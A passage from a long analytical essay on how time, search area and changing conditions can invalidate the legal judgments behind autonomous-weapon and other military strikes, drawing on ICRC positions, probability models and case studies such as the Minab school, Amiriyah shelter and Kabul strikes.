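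Trumbull argues that the law does not require the attacker to be certain. The ICRC is stricter and considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On that view, the officer would also have to deal with the last four buses.

### Does size matter if the area is empty?

By the formula, a search of 2,000 square km of empty desert is less dangerous than a search of 20 square km around a village, because the chance of a wrongful attack depends on the number of false targets in the area, not on its size. If the desert has no false targets, n is zero and so is the chance of a wrongful attack. Even with one false target per 1,000 square km and q = 0.1, the chance would be 18% after a search of all 2,000 square km. An empty desert also has few different kinds of places to assess. According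 to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep them out.

However, someone has to establish that a large area is empty and keep it that way. In December 1988, a US Navy jet using a missile range of several thousand square miles off Hawaii fired an unarmed Harpoon anti-ship missile at a target ship from beyond visual range. The Navy had issued a notice four days earlier that the range would be in use, but the missile hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed a crewman (*Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1988).

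The Navy said the freighter had been in restricted waters and had diverted the missile from its target. The captain said he had followed a course given by the range, which told him 40 minutes before the strike that he was clear of the danger area. A Navy spokesman said it was standard practice to survey the area before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day.

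The jet's crew had a particular ship in mind, whereas a loitering munition makes an open-ended search. But the case is still a good test of the idea that an almost empty area is safe. The range had very little civilian shipping, yet a single freighter was enough to make it unsafe, because the missile could home on it as readily as on the target ship. Whichever account is right, someone was wrong about where the freighter was, and the range was too large for anyone to check at a glance.

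A larger search area therefore multiplies the risk from whatever it contains and makes it harder to find out what is there, though size is not dangerous in itself. This is a reason to limit both size and contents. The ICRC (2026) asks for limits on geographic scope and, separately, for a rule that users activate these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

### When the weapon keeps covering new ground

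A munition searches its area gradually. Kish and colleagues calculate the area it has covered as the width of the strip its sensor sees, multiplied by its speed and the time it has been searching. If the strip is 200 m wide and the munition flies at 100 km/h, it covers 20 square km per hour. In the six-hour example, it would search its whole area in the first hour and then repeat the search five times.

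If no real targets are present, the chance of a wrongful attack after the first hour is 18%, as before. If nothing moves and the software treats each object the same way every time, the later passes add no risk. But if traffic replaces all the false targets between passes, six passes are equivalent to searching 120 square km of new ground, and the chance rises to 70%. The more false targets are replaced between passes, the closer the chance will be to 70%.

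A faster search allows more passes. A munition that loitered over Trumbull's 100 square miles for 24 hours, searching as fast as LOCAAS, the small US munition described earlier, would search the whole area 24 times.

If the officer sets an area of 120 square km, the munition flies over new ground for all six hours. The chance of a wrongful attack is 18% after one hour and rises to 33% after two and 70% after six, even if the density of false targets stays the same. The pictures also get older during the flight, so they are least reliable for the ground the munition reaches last.

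If farmers and builders start up their machines during the morning, the density of false targets may rise as well. If it climbs steadily from 0.1 per square km at 08:00 to 0.2 at 14:00, the average along the munition's path is 0.15, and the chance of a wrongful attack over the six hours is 83% instead of 70%. If the officer ended the search at 11:00, the munition would cover half as much ground and avoid the hours with the most machines, and the chance would be 53%.

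## What has happened when strikes rested on outdated assessments?

Armed forces rarely publish enough to show what they believed before a strike, but the records of three US attacks nearly do. In each attack, people chose a single building or vehicle and approved the strike on it. Neither a large search area nor a machine's choice of target can explain the results, so the effect of old or faulty information is easier to see. The relevant change had happened at least ten years before the strike on a school in Minab, probably no more than four weeks before the bombing of a shelter in Baghdad, and partly in the minutes before the strike in Kabul.

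### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, still used. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian harm.

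The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. Officers at CENTCOM used those data to create the strike coordinates. This account comes from people briefed on a preliminary US inquiry, who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. If it is right, the label described the site as it had been ten to thirteen years earlier.

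The officers correctly believed that a building stood at those coordinates, but they misjudged it as lawful to attack because they relied on information that had been correct ten years earlier. Their forecast of civilian harm failed for the same reason, since they expected a naval building and it was full of children. Their judgment was already wrong when they made it in 2026. A cruise missile's flight adds a few hours at most, so a shorter flight would have made no difference.

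The US military had several chances to correct the label. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026), cites a US official who said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. The discovery did not reach the people who developed targets. According to press reports summarised in a letter from about two dozen senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), this was because the analyst had entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years but never updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a separate letter that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. Such reviews can do harm because they make an outdated assessment look current.

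CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that commanders had also bypassed explicit warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to the American news site Common Dreams. The alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, CNN's Zachary Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

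The length of the list makes the rush easier to understand. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Suppose a military building has one chance in a thousand each year of passing into civilian use. After ten years, about 1% of such buildings would be mislabeled, or 55 out of 5,500. The rate is invented, and not every entry was ten years old. Still, a list this long can be 99% accurate and contain dozens of civilian buildings, and only rechecking each entry will find them.

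Keeping the data current also takes staff. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites was out of date. Cuts to the office under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped its work updating the list. CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, a US official told The Intercept (2026).

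### The last hour at the school

The label had been wrong for a decade, but the number of people in the building was changing by the minute. Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and staff in Minab started phoning parents when they heard the news. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Witnesses said the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20.

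By then, parents had collected 14 of teacher Nasim Neyestani's 22 pupils. She and the other eight died. Adults were still arriving to fetch children, and the local prosecutor later counted seven parents among the dead. A teacher who survived said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the prayer room, where staff had just taken pupils for protection.

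Even an attacker with a perfect record of the school's normal timetable would therefore have been wrong about who was inside, because the attack on Tehran had changed what people did in Minab, more than 1,000 km away, within about an hour. This change in behavior matters little for the lawfulness of the strike, since the school was not a lawful target at any hour. But it would matter a great deal for a strike on the actual naval base next door, where an attacker would have to forecast how many parents and children might be in the street.

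### What the US has confirmed

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, and Iranian officials have also given a total of at least 175. In April the prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156, a figure that includes a fetus. Airwars, which matched names across independent sources, puts the toll at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has confirmed much less than the press has reported. According to the Miami Herald, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told the Senate in May that a US bomb may have destroyed the school. Five days later he told a House committee that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but he would not confirm that the preliminary inquiry had found the US at fault. He said the inquiry's only outcome was his order for a fuller investigation by someone outside his command. He also called the site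 an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). Airwars, in a file last updated on 8 October 2026, still lists the official US position as "under investigation", with no civilian deaths conceded. President Trump first blamed Iran, but in July he said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake had led to the strike.

An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. Cohen's sources said the military had also held off on a standard third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

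Some claims about Minab have stronger support than others. Anyone can check the satellite images, which show a school separate from the base. Munitions experts identified remnants from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the US used in this war. Anonymous officials said that officers relied on old data. Several news organisations heard this independently, including Reuters (2026), which had two sources, and it fits the images. The claim that warnings were bypassed has weaker support because it comes from three sources of a single broadcaster. The outlets and senators who repeated it added no confirmation.

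Investigators also examined whether artificial intelligence had caused the mistake. The military's Maven system, which works with Anthropic's Claude model, helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

A similar human error occurred in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In both cases, each office could assume that another had checked the target. Just Security, an American online journal on national security law, notes that the Minab school was recognisable in open-source satellite images by February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) therefore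 treats the reported use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### The Amiriyah shelter

In Baghdad in 1991, US forces misjudged a building whose history they knew. Before dawn on 13 February, in the fourth week of the air war against Iraq, two US stealth aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a bunker in Amiriyah, a residential district. The bombs went through the roof and killed civilians who were spending the night there. In *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991), Human Rights Watch estimated that 200 to 300 people died, while Iraq put the number at more than 400.

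Iraq had built the bunker as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran in the 1980s. US planners knew this, but believed that Iraq had since turned it into a military command post. According to the US Department of Defense's final report to Congress, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), they believed this because the bunker had camouflage, barbed wire, and armed guards at the entrance. The department said that Iraqi authorities had let some civilians, apparently the families of officers who worked there, sleep on the level above the command post. The planners did not know about the civilians.

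On this account, the bunker was a lawful target and the forecast of civilian harm was wrong. Families slept there because the bombing came at night, so a picture taken at noon would have shown the guards and the wire but not the families. They had little reason to sleep in a bunker before the air war began on 17 January, so the change was probably less than four weeks old. Whether the forecast was out of date depends on when planners last had good information about who used the building, and the department did not give a date.

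Human Rights Watch disputes the department's account. Residents told its researchers that signs marked the building as a public shelter and that civilians had used it throughout the air war. If the residents were right, the planners' forecast of civilian harm was wrong from the start, and if there was also no command post, the planners were wrong from the start to believe the bunker was a lawful target. The organisation argued that even if the shelter had become a military site, the US should have warned civilians that it no longer regarded the shelter as protected.

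The camouflage and guards were recent evidence about what the army was doing, but the building's purpose in the previous war was better evidence about where families would go when bombs fell. A building can be both a shelter and a command post, so an officer who replaces the old entry "shelter" with "command post" loses the record of that earlier purpose.

### The car in Kabul

The Kabul strike relied on very recent information. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Three days later, US forces expected another attack and had drones follow a white Toyota Corolla through the city for about eight hours. When the car pulled into a courtyard, a drone crew fired a Hellfire missile at it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

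Analysts had linked the car to a suspected Islamic State hideout and interpreted the rest of Ahmadi's day on that basis. The containers he had loaded seemed to be explosives, but journalists later found that they were probably full of water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

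The belief that the car was a lawful target was therefore wrong from the start, rather than out of date. Watching for longer did not correct it, because the analysts fitted each new observation to what they already believed. In the models of elapsed time, a new picture always improves the forecast, but in practice it does so only if whoever looks at it is prepared to change their mind.

The forecast of harm to bystanders did change during the attack. Relatives said children ran out to meet the car when it came home. Said's team found that video showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported in 2021 that the CIA warned of civilians at the site, possibly including children, after the crew had fired and seconds before the missile hit.

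A judgment that nobody else was in the courtyard could thus have been right when the car turned in and wrong by launch. The evidence was on the screen for about two minutes while the crew could still have held their fire, but after the launch only seconds remained. The Associated Press notes in its article on Minab that the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described the operation in less than a month.

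### Civilians who arrive after the weapon is released

The US-led coalition against the Islamic State has also recorded changes in these last seconds. When someone alleged that a strike in Iraq or Syria had harmed civilians, coalition staff compared the allegation with strike records and any available video to decide whether it was credible. The public reports describe many of the confirmed incidents in only a sentence or two, but in some of them the coalition reported that a civilian entered the target area after the aircraft had released its weapon. The forecast of harm could then have been sound at the moment of release and out of date by the time the weapon hit.

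The coalition acknowledged killing at least 1,417 civilians in nearly 35,000 strikes from 2014 onwards. Independent estimates are several times higher. The short entries show that late arrivals happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

The occupancy model can give a rough estimate of how often someone arrives while a bomb is falling. If people arrive at an empty spot at a rate of 0.1 per hour, as in the earlier example of the wood, the chance that someone arrives during a 30-second fall is about 0.08%. An officer could reasonably ignore a risk that small in one strike, but over 35,000 strikes on such spots, it would lead to about 29 late arrivals, or about 290 if the rate were one per hour. When a munition searches for six hours with nobody watching, civilians have 720 times as long to enter the area as they do during the bomb's fall.

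The coalition's staff also had difficulty confirming that someone had really arrived late, because they often had to rely on video from the aircraft, which shows people only when they are outdoors and in the frame. Someone who walks out of a house after the bomb's release looks like a new arrival but may have been there all day. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), the journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 of the military's assessments for The New York Times and found that the military had often failed to detect civilians who were already present. Some strikes with recorded late arrivals may therefore have rested on judgments that were wrong from the start.

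### Pattern-of-life checks in Afghanistan

If attackers so often fail to notice people who are already there, watching a place for longer before a strike should help. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied this using the military's records of operations and civilian casualties in Afghanistan. They found that pattern-of-life checks before an attack reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

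The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 359 civilians killed by air strikes in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops was rising. Nobody can say how much of that fall came from the checks, because this was not an experiment and other things changed in the same years. In 2009, for example, the commander of the international forces also restricted air strikes on houses. The finding about missions is perhaps more useful, because the usual objection to waiting is that the target will escape. If targets stayed two hours on average, as in the dwell-time model, an extra half hour of watching would lose 22% of them. If waiting hindered missions so little in practice, many of the targets in Afghanistan must have stayed longer, or troops must have found other ways to deal with them.

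The three strikes suggest which mistakes such a check can catch. In Minab, observers watching on one school morning would have seen hundreds of children walking into the building. At Amiriyah, they would have needed to watch in the evening, because they could have missed the families during the day. In Kabul, observers watched the driver for eight hours without learning that he was an aid worker. Watching his home for longer might at least have shown that children lived there.

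### Weapons that search on their own

There is no well-documented case of a weapon searching on its own and striking on an outdated assessment. The best-known candidate is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported the next year that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating troops. The panel wrote that users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any particular munition had chosen its own target, or whom it had hit. The Harpoon missile that struck the freighter Jagvivek off Hawaii in 1988 homed in on the wrong ship by itself, but the crew that launched it had fired it at a particular target.

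To classify a loitering munition strike in the same way as the Minab and Kabul strikes, investigators would need to know what the user believed when activating the weapon, how old that information was, and what was in front of the sensor when the weapon attacked. In Kabul, investigators had hours of video and could question the people who had watched it. If a munition searches without human supervision and destroys itself on impact, there may be no video and no witness on the attacker's side.

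## Why does the ICRC say that time, area and changing conditions can invalidate a judgment?

When a munition searches alone, nobody on the attacker's side might see what it hits, so the user has to settle the legal questions before the search begins. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC therefore concludes that users of autonomous weapons must limit how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers and how changeable that area is. Only states can make treaties, and they disagree about how much of this the law already requires. But states have given the ICRC a mandate to protect people affected by war, and it has helped develop many of the existing rules on weapons.

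### Why the judgment has to come first

The ICRC starts from the premise that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. It cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through people's decisions and actions. People must also judge whether the machine's technical tasks, such as comparing heat with a profile, are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

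The ICRC argues that people can make these assessments only before activating an autonomous weapon, because by definition the weapon then selects and strikes targets without them. This doesn't quite follow from the definition. A weapon that needs no further human action may still allow it, and an operator watching a video feed can reassess the situation and call off the strike. The claim is fully true only of a munition that nobody is watching, like the one in the six-hour example.

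It also matters when an attack legally begins. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle whether an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when someone activates it or when it selects a target. The ICRC argues for activation, though it acknowledges that others disagree. In support, it cites a 1996 CCW protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The ICRC also treats each engagement as a separate attack, so if a weapon engages four vehicles one after another, that counts as four attacks, all of which began at activation.

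In the six-hour example, this choice affects the duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful. If the attack starts at 08:00, the duty lasts for the whole search. If it starts only when the munition selects an excavator at 13:00, anyone would have only a few seconds to call it off.

### Every possible strike

Because the user can't know which object will trigger the weapon, the ICRC says the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, and must allow for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. In the earlier example, shelling at 10:00 drove people into the wood. An officer could have foreseen this if their own army had scheduled the shelling, but perhaps not if it was an unexpected enemy attack.

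For a rough count, suppose one assessment covers one of the example's 320 squares of 250 m by 250 m for one hour. A six-hour search of the whole area then needs 1,920 assessments, while searching half the area for half the time needs 480. If conditions change so fast that an assessment stays valid for only ten minutes, the original search needs 11,520. An officer can often assess similar squares together, such as those in a rarely visited forest, but not those in a village on market day. The ICRC doesn't make this calculation, but it holds that the user can assess every strike only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

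It adds that changes become more likely and larger as the area grows, the search lasts longer and the situation becomes more dynamic. The effects of duration and dynamism follow from the occupancy model. Area matters because a larger area contains more places that might change, even though no single place changes faster. If each of the 320 squares has a 1% chance of a relevant change during the search, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changes is 96%. For a quarter of the area, or 80 squares, the chance is 55%. A single change can invalidate a judgment that has to hold for every square, even if the munition strikes elsewhere.

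In its earlier recommendations, the ICRC (2021) named other factors that raise the risk, including targets whose legal status can change rapidly and a higher number of strikes.

### Will the object still be a target?

Because a target's legal status can change, the ICRC argues that users can comply with the principle of distinction only if they set these weapons against types of target whose legal classification "will likely remain stable" from activation until the strike. Whether a type of target meets this test depends on how long its status usually lasts compared with how long the search takes.

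Tanks, military radars, fighter jets and warships pass the test. Their contribution to military action depends little on the day's events, and few civilian objects resemble them. Even for these, the ICRC accepts classification in advance only "to some extent". One reason is that destroying the object must still offer a military advantage at the time of the strike. If the attacker's own troops capture a tank at 11:00, it will still fit the profile at noon, but destroying it would no longer offer that advantage.

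A judgment that a requisitioned civilian truck is a military objective can become invalid during the search, because the truck's status can change. If the enemy returns it to its owner at 10:00, it becomes a civilian object again, although its engine and outline are the same. The ICRC pointed out in 2021 that identical vehicles can also differ in status at the same moment. If the enemy has taken 10 of the 50 trucks of that model in the area, and the munition strikes the first one it finds, there is a four in five chance that the truck is civilian, however short the search is.

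Unlike a truck, a bridge never moves, so an attacker's belief that it is there can stay correct for decades, and software could learn to recognise it. But if the bridge is a target only because enemy forces are about to cross it, its status depends on their plans. If they turn back at 09:00, it stops being a target, though it looks exactly as it did at 08:00. To classify an object by its purpose, an attacker has to work out what the enemy intends, and the ICRC considers the clues too varied to put into a target profile. An officer who knows about the crossing can order a strike on that particular bridge, but a munition that searches for bridges would treat every bridge in the area alike.

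A soldier's status can change within seconds, through surrender or a wound. States disagree on the signs of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look like one who is about to aim it. Whether a civilian is a lawful target can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the other side, but not if it is personal gain.

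A time limit would not solve this problem, because a soldier could surrender during a six-minute search as well as a six-hour one. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It also warns that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Among objects, it wants users to attack only those that are military objectives by nature, because a general profile cannot capture the circumstances that turn other objects into targets.

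These two rules leave a gap for tank crews who surrender. A crew can surrender as quickly as soldiers on foot, but a munition that searches for the tank's heat won't detect the surrender. The ban would not protect the crew because it would cover only weapons that people trigger or whose target profile represents people.

The ban also has an ethical basis, which the October 2025 paper leaves aside. In 2021 the ICRC argued that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies, because that removes human agency and with it the possibility that a person will decide not to use force even when it would be lawful.

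### When harm and advantage both change

A strike can be disproportionate even if the target's classification is stable. To judge proportionality, the officer must forecast the civilian harm and the military advantage without knowing where or when the strike will happen.

Civilian harm includes indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power after a strike cuts a cable. The ICRC counts these effects however far away or however much later they occur, provided they are reasonably foreseeable. If a tank moves from the wood to a spot beside the village's water pump, a strike on it could do far more civilian harm than before, even with nobody nearby. Civilian harm is especially hard to forecast in cities, where military and civilian objects are close together and share infrastructure.

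The advantage from destroying identical objects also changes as the wider battle develops. In an older dispute over military advantage, several states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that it must be assessed for an attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars can count together if they all serve an attack on the enemy's air defence system. But it insists that such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that the advantage from unrelated strikes must be considered separately.

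Suppose a munition is searching for radars to protect aircraft that will cross the area at 10:00. It finds its first one at 13:00, after the aircraft have returned. The radar is still a military objective by nature, so it passes the stability test. But destroying it no longer protects the aircraft, so harm to civilians that would have been acceptable at 09:30 may now be excessive. To reduce the risk of such changes, the ICRC considers it essential to limit how long such weapons operate, the area they cover and the number of strikes they make, and to use them only where there are no civilians.

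### Why advance instructions are not enough

According to the ICRC, instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty in Article 57(2)(b) to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after the attacker has issued them. An officer who bans strikes in the village and orders the search to end at 11:00 would therefore still have that duty.

The information behind the decision must also be timely. The attacker has to collect and analyse it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In the six-hour example, the officer's pictures were an hour old at 08:00. Relying on them would be hard to defend if the drone was still nearby and could have taken new pictures at 07:55.

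"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made possible. It therefore rejects the argument that an attacker has no duty to check after releasing an unwatched munition because checking is then impossible. If the attacker also has a remotely controlled munition with a working video link, the law may require the attacker to use it instead. A timer that switches the weapon off doesn't fulfil the duty to check by itself, though it may be a reason to choose one weapon over another.

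This reply is weaker when the enemy jams communications, because a remotely controlled weapon may then be useless. The ability to operate without a communications link is also one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons. The officer would still have to consider waiting, or using a weapon that someone can aim at a known target. But if neither is practical, the duty to keep checking requires little, and the legality of the attack depends almost entirely on the forecast made before activation.

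### From predictability to the user's judgment

The ICRC's earlier *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains the limits on time and area differently, in terms of predictability. It draws on a 2018 meeting with independent experts about civilian systems and distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what outcome it will produce. For example, a user may understand exactly how a Harpy compares radar signals and still not know which radar it will hit. The outcome becomes harder to predict when the weapon is free to act for longer and over a larger area, and limits on both can make it more predictable. Later that year, the ICRC was still asking states whether there should be limits on duration and area.

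By May 2021 the ICRC had decided that binding law was needed. It now also warned that a user's determinations could be "invalidated by a change of circumstances". Limits on duration, area and scale were meant to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". This new reason is broader than the earlier one, because even a weapon that works predictably can act on an outdated judgment. A landmine may work exactly as designed, but the person who laid it to stop soldiers could not know who would be walking there a year later.

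The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) clarified that the law does not necessarily require someone to control the weapon directly at every stage, but does require control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. A user can therefore exercise control in advance by choosing where and for how long the weapon searches, provided that those choices really limit what it can hit.

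The October 2025 paper then set out the full legal argument, including that the attack begins at activation and that every possible strike must be assessed. The version the ICRC put online in March 2026 has a new executive summary and editorial changes but takes no new position. In October, the ICRC wrote that the window for regulating these weapons before they were developed and used in conflicts was closing. In the March version, it warns instead that emerging patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse.

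In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC applies the argument to the states' draft. It objects that the draft no longer restricts these weapons to military objectives by nature. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

### Existing law and the treaty the ICRC wants

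The ICRC presents some of its conclusions as readings of existing law and others as proposals for a treaty. These are easy to confuse because the ICRC bases both on the same rules.

| Subject | What existing law requires, according to the ICRC | What it wants in a new treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Users must be able to anticipate and limit the effects | An explicit ban |
| Weapons that target people | Users must not attack protected people, which is very hard to ensure | A complete ban |
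| Weapons that target objects | The target's classification must be likely to stay stable | Military objectives by nature only |
| Duration and area | Every possible strike must be lawful, which requires strict constraints | Explicit limits on duration, area and number of strikes |
| Civilians in the area | Attackers must take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |

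Limiting targets to military objectives by nature, rather than to objects whose classification is stable, is a smaller change than it seems, because the ICRC already finds it "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that any other object will be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. A treaty would turn this assessment into a fixed rule, so a commander could no longer argue that a particular warehouse was certain to remain a military depot all day.

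The proposed treaty rule about civilians is much stricter than existing law, which allows some incidental harm. Under the proposed rule, a single farmhouse could be enough to rule out using an autonomous weapon in that area.

The ICRC has described how its proposals relate to existing law in different ways. In October 2025, it wrote that its recommendations are grounded in existing law, and that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of them. In August 2026, it said that new rules should go beyond existing law where necessary. Both statements can be true, since some proposals clarify the law and others add to it. But a state that rejects the treaty could cite the second statement as evidence that the law does not yet contain the treaty's limits.

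Neither the existing rules nor the proposals set a limit in hours or square kilometres. The argument is enough to conclude that a judgment becomes less reliable with more time, more ground and faster change, but not to decide whether six hours over 20 square kilometres is too much.

### Does the law require certainty about every strike?

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful would rule out almost any search. In the example with one false target per 10 square km and a one in ten chance of attacking each, the officer would have to cut the search area from 20 square km to 1 to lower the chance of a wrongful attack to 1%, and could eliminate that chance only by not searching at all.

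The law requires less than certainty, since its rules refer to what is feasible and what the attacker could expect. Soldiers with ordinary weapons can lawfully attack a target they have reasonably but wrongly identified. A special requirement of certainty would need a justification that the ICRC does not give.

The ICRC's other statements suggest a milder standard. In 2021 it said that limits should help users to be "reasonably certain" that an attack will comply with the law. In 2024 it wrote of predicting effects with a "reasonable degree of certainty", a phrase it repeated in October 2025. The ICRC probably means that users must consider every kind of strike they can reasonably foresee and be reasonably confident that each would be lawful. For example, they would have to plan for excavators in a district full of building sites, but not for a single excavator that someone had hidden in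 a barn.

The ICRC does not say how likely a wrongful strike must be before the user should have expected it. An 18% chance is hard to call remote, but lawyers would disagree about a chance of one in a thousand. Scholars have proposed other tests of whether a judgment still covers the eventual strike.

Another objection concerns averages. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a single house after weighing, as part of one decision, a 10% chance that ten people are in the cellar. It may seem inconsistent to forbid the same approach in the earlier search of a town, where one strike in ten would kill ten people.

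The officer can tell the town from the fields on a map and exclude it before activation, but no boundary on a map could remove the risk to people who may be in the cellar without also ruling out the strike. The duty to take feasible precautions therefore supports the ICRC's position wherever users can tell in advance which strikes are dangerous. Where they cannot, as when people might be under any of a thousand similar trees, they have to rely on some kind of average.

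### Why limit time and area if civilians must be absent?

If the search area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the munition can't hit any, so extra limits on time and area may seem redundant.

The ICRC has not always asked for civilians to be completely absent. In 2021 it gave their absence only as an example of a limit on where to use these weapons. The treaty wording it proposed in 2024 mentions avoiding "concentrations of civilians", which would let a munition search farmland with scattered houses. States might well prefer this looser version, and the people in those houses would then depend much more on limits on time and area for their protection.

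A judgment that an area is empty can go out of date. In 2021 the ICRC gave the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, as an example of such an area. Suppose a weapon searches a circle there with a radius of 10 km for six hours. A freighter at 15 knots (28 km/h) can travel 167 km in that time. To be sure that no freighter will enter the circle, the user has to know that there are none within 177 km of its centre when the search starts, an area of about 98,000 square km.

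If the search lasts only one hour, the area to check shrinks to about 4,500 square km. A one-hour search with a radius of 100 km would require checking about 51,000 square km. Keeping searches short and their areas small therefore makes it practical to confirm that civilians will stay absent. A user who knows the shipping routes could check less, but would then be relying on a pattern that a storm or the war itself might change.

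Some risks remain even when no civilians are present. A crew may surrender, the attacker's own troops may advance into the area, or a strike may lose its military purpose. All of these become more likely as the search goes on.

The limits can matter less for civilians where a fence keeps them out. A fence around a guarded military base may do that for months, so a 24-hour search there need not be much more dangerous to them than a six-hour one. But attackers can rarely fence off ground that the enemy holds, which is often where they want a loitering munition to search.

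## When does the earlier human decision still govern the strike?

Legal scholars have proposed several tests of whether a judgment made before activation still covers what the weapon does later. Many of their disagreements stem from whether IHL regulates only the effects of military action or also requires people to make certain judgments themselves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac raise this question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). If only effects matter, the officer in the six-hour example needs a good forecast of what the munition will hit. If people must also judge, even an excellent forecast may not be enough.

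### A decision for each attack

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff tie human control to the individual attack, which they say must have limits in time and space. Like the ICRC, Moyes stresses that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on people. He therefore argued at an ICRC expert meeting in 2016 that a machine may not attack a military objective unless a person has applied legal judgment to an attack on that specific objective at that time. Programming the capacity for legal judgment into a machine would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law", in a phrase Sari quotes.

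Without the limits in time and space, the test would be easy to pass. A commander could approve "the attack on the enemy's armour" on the first day of a war and claim that this decision still covered a strike three months later in another province. In *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm of Article 36 notes that most commentators accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several targets. Strikes on a radar and on the missile launcher beside it can therefore belong to the same attack. But a commander who approves a broader attack has decided less about each strike within it.

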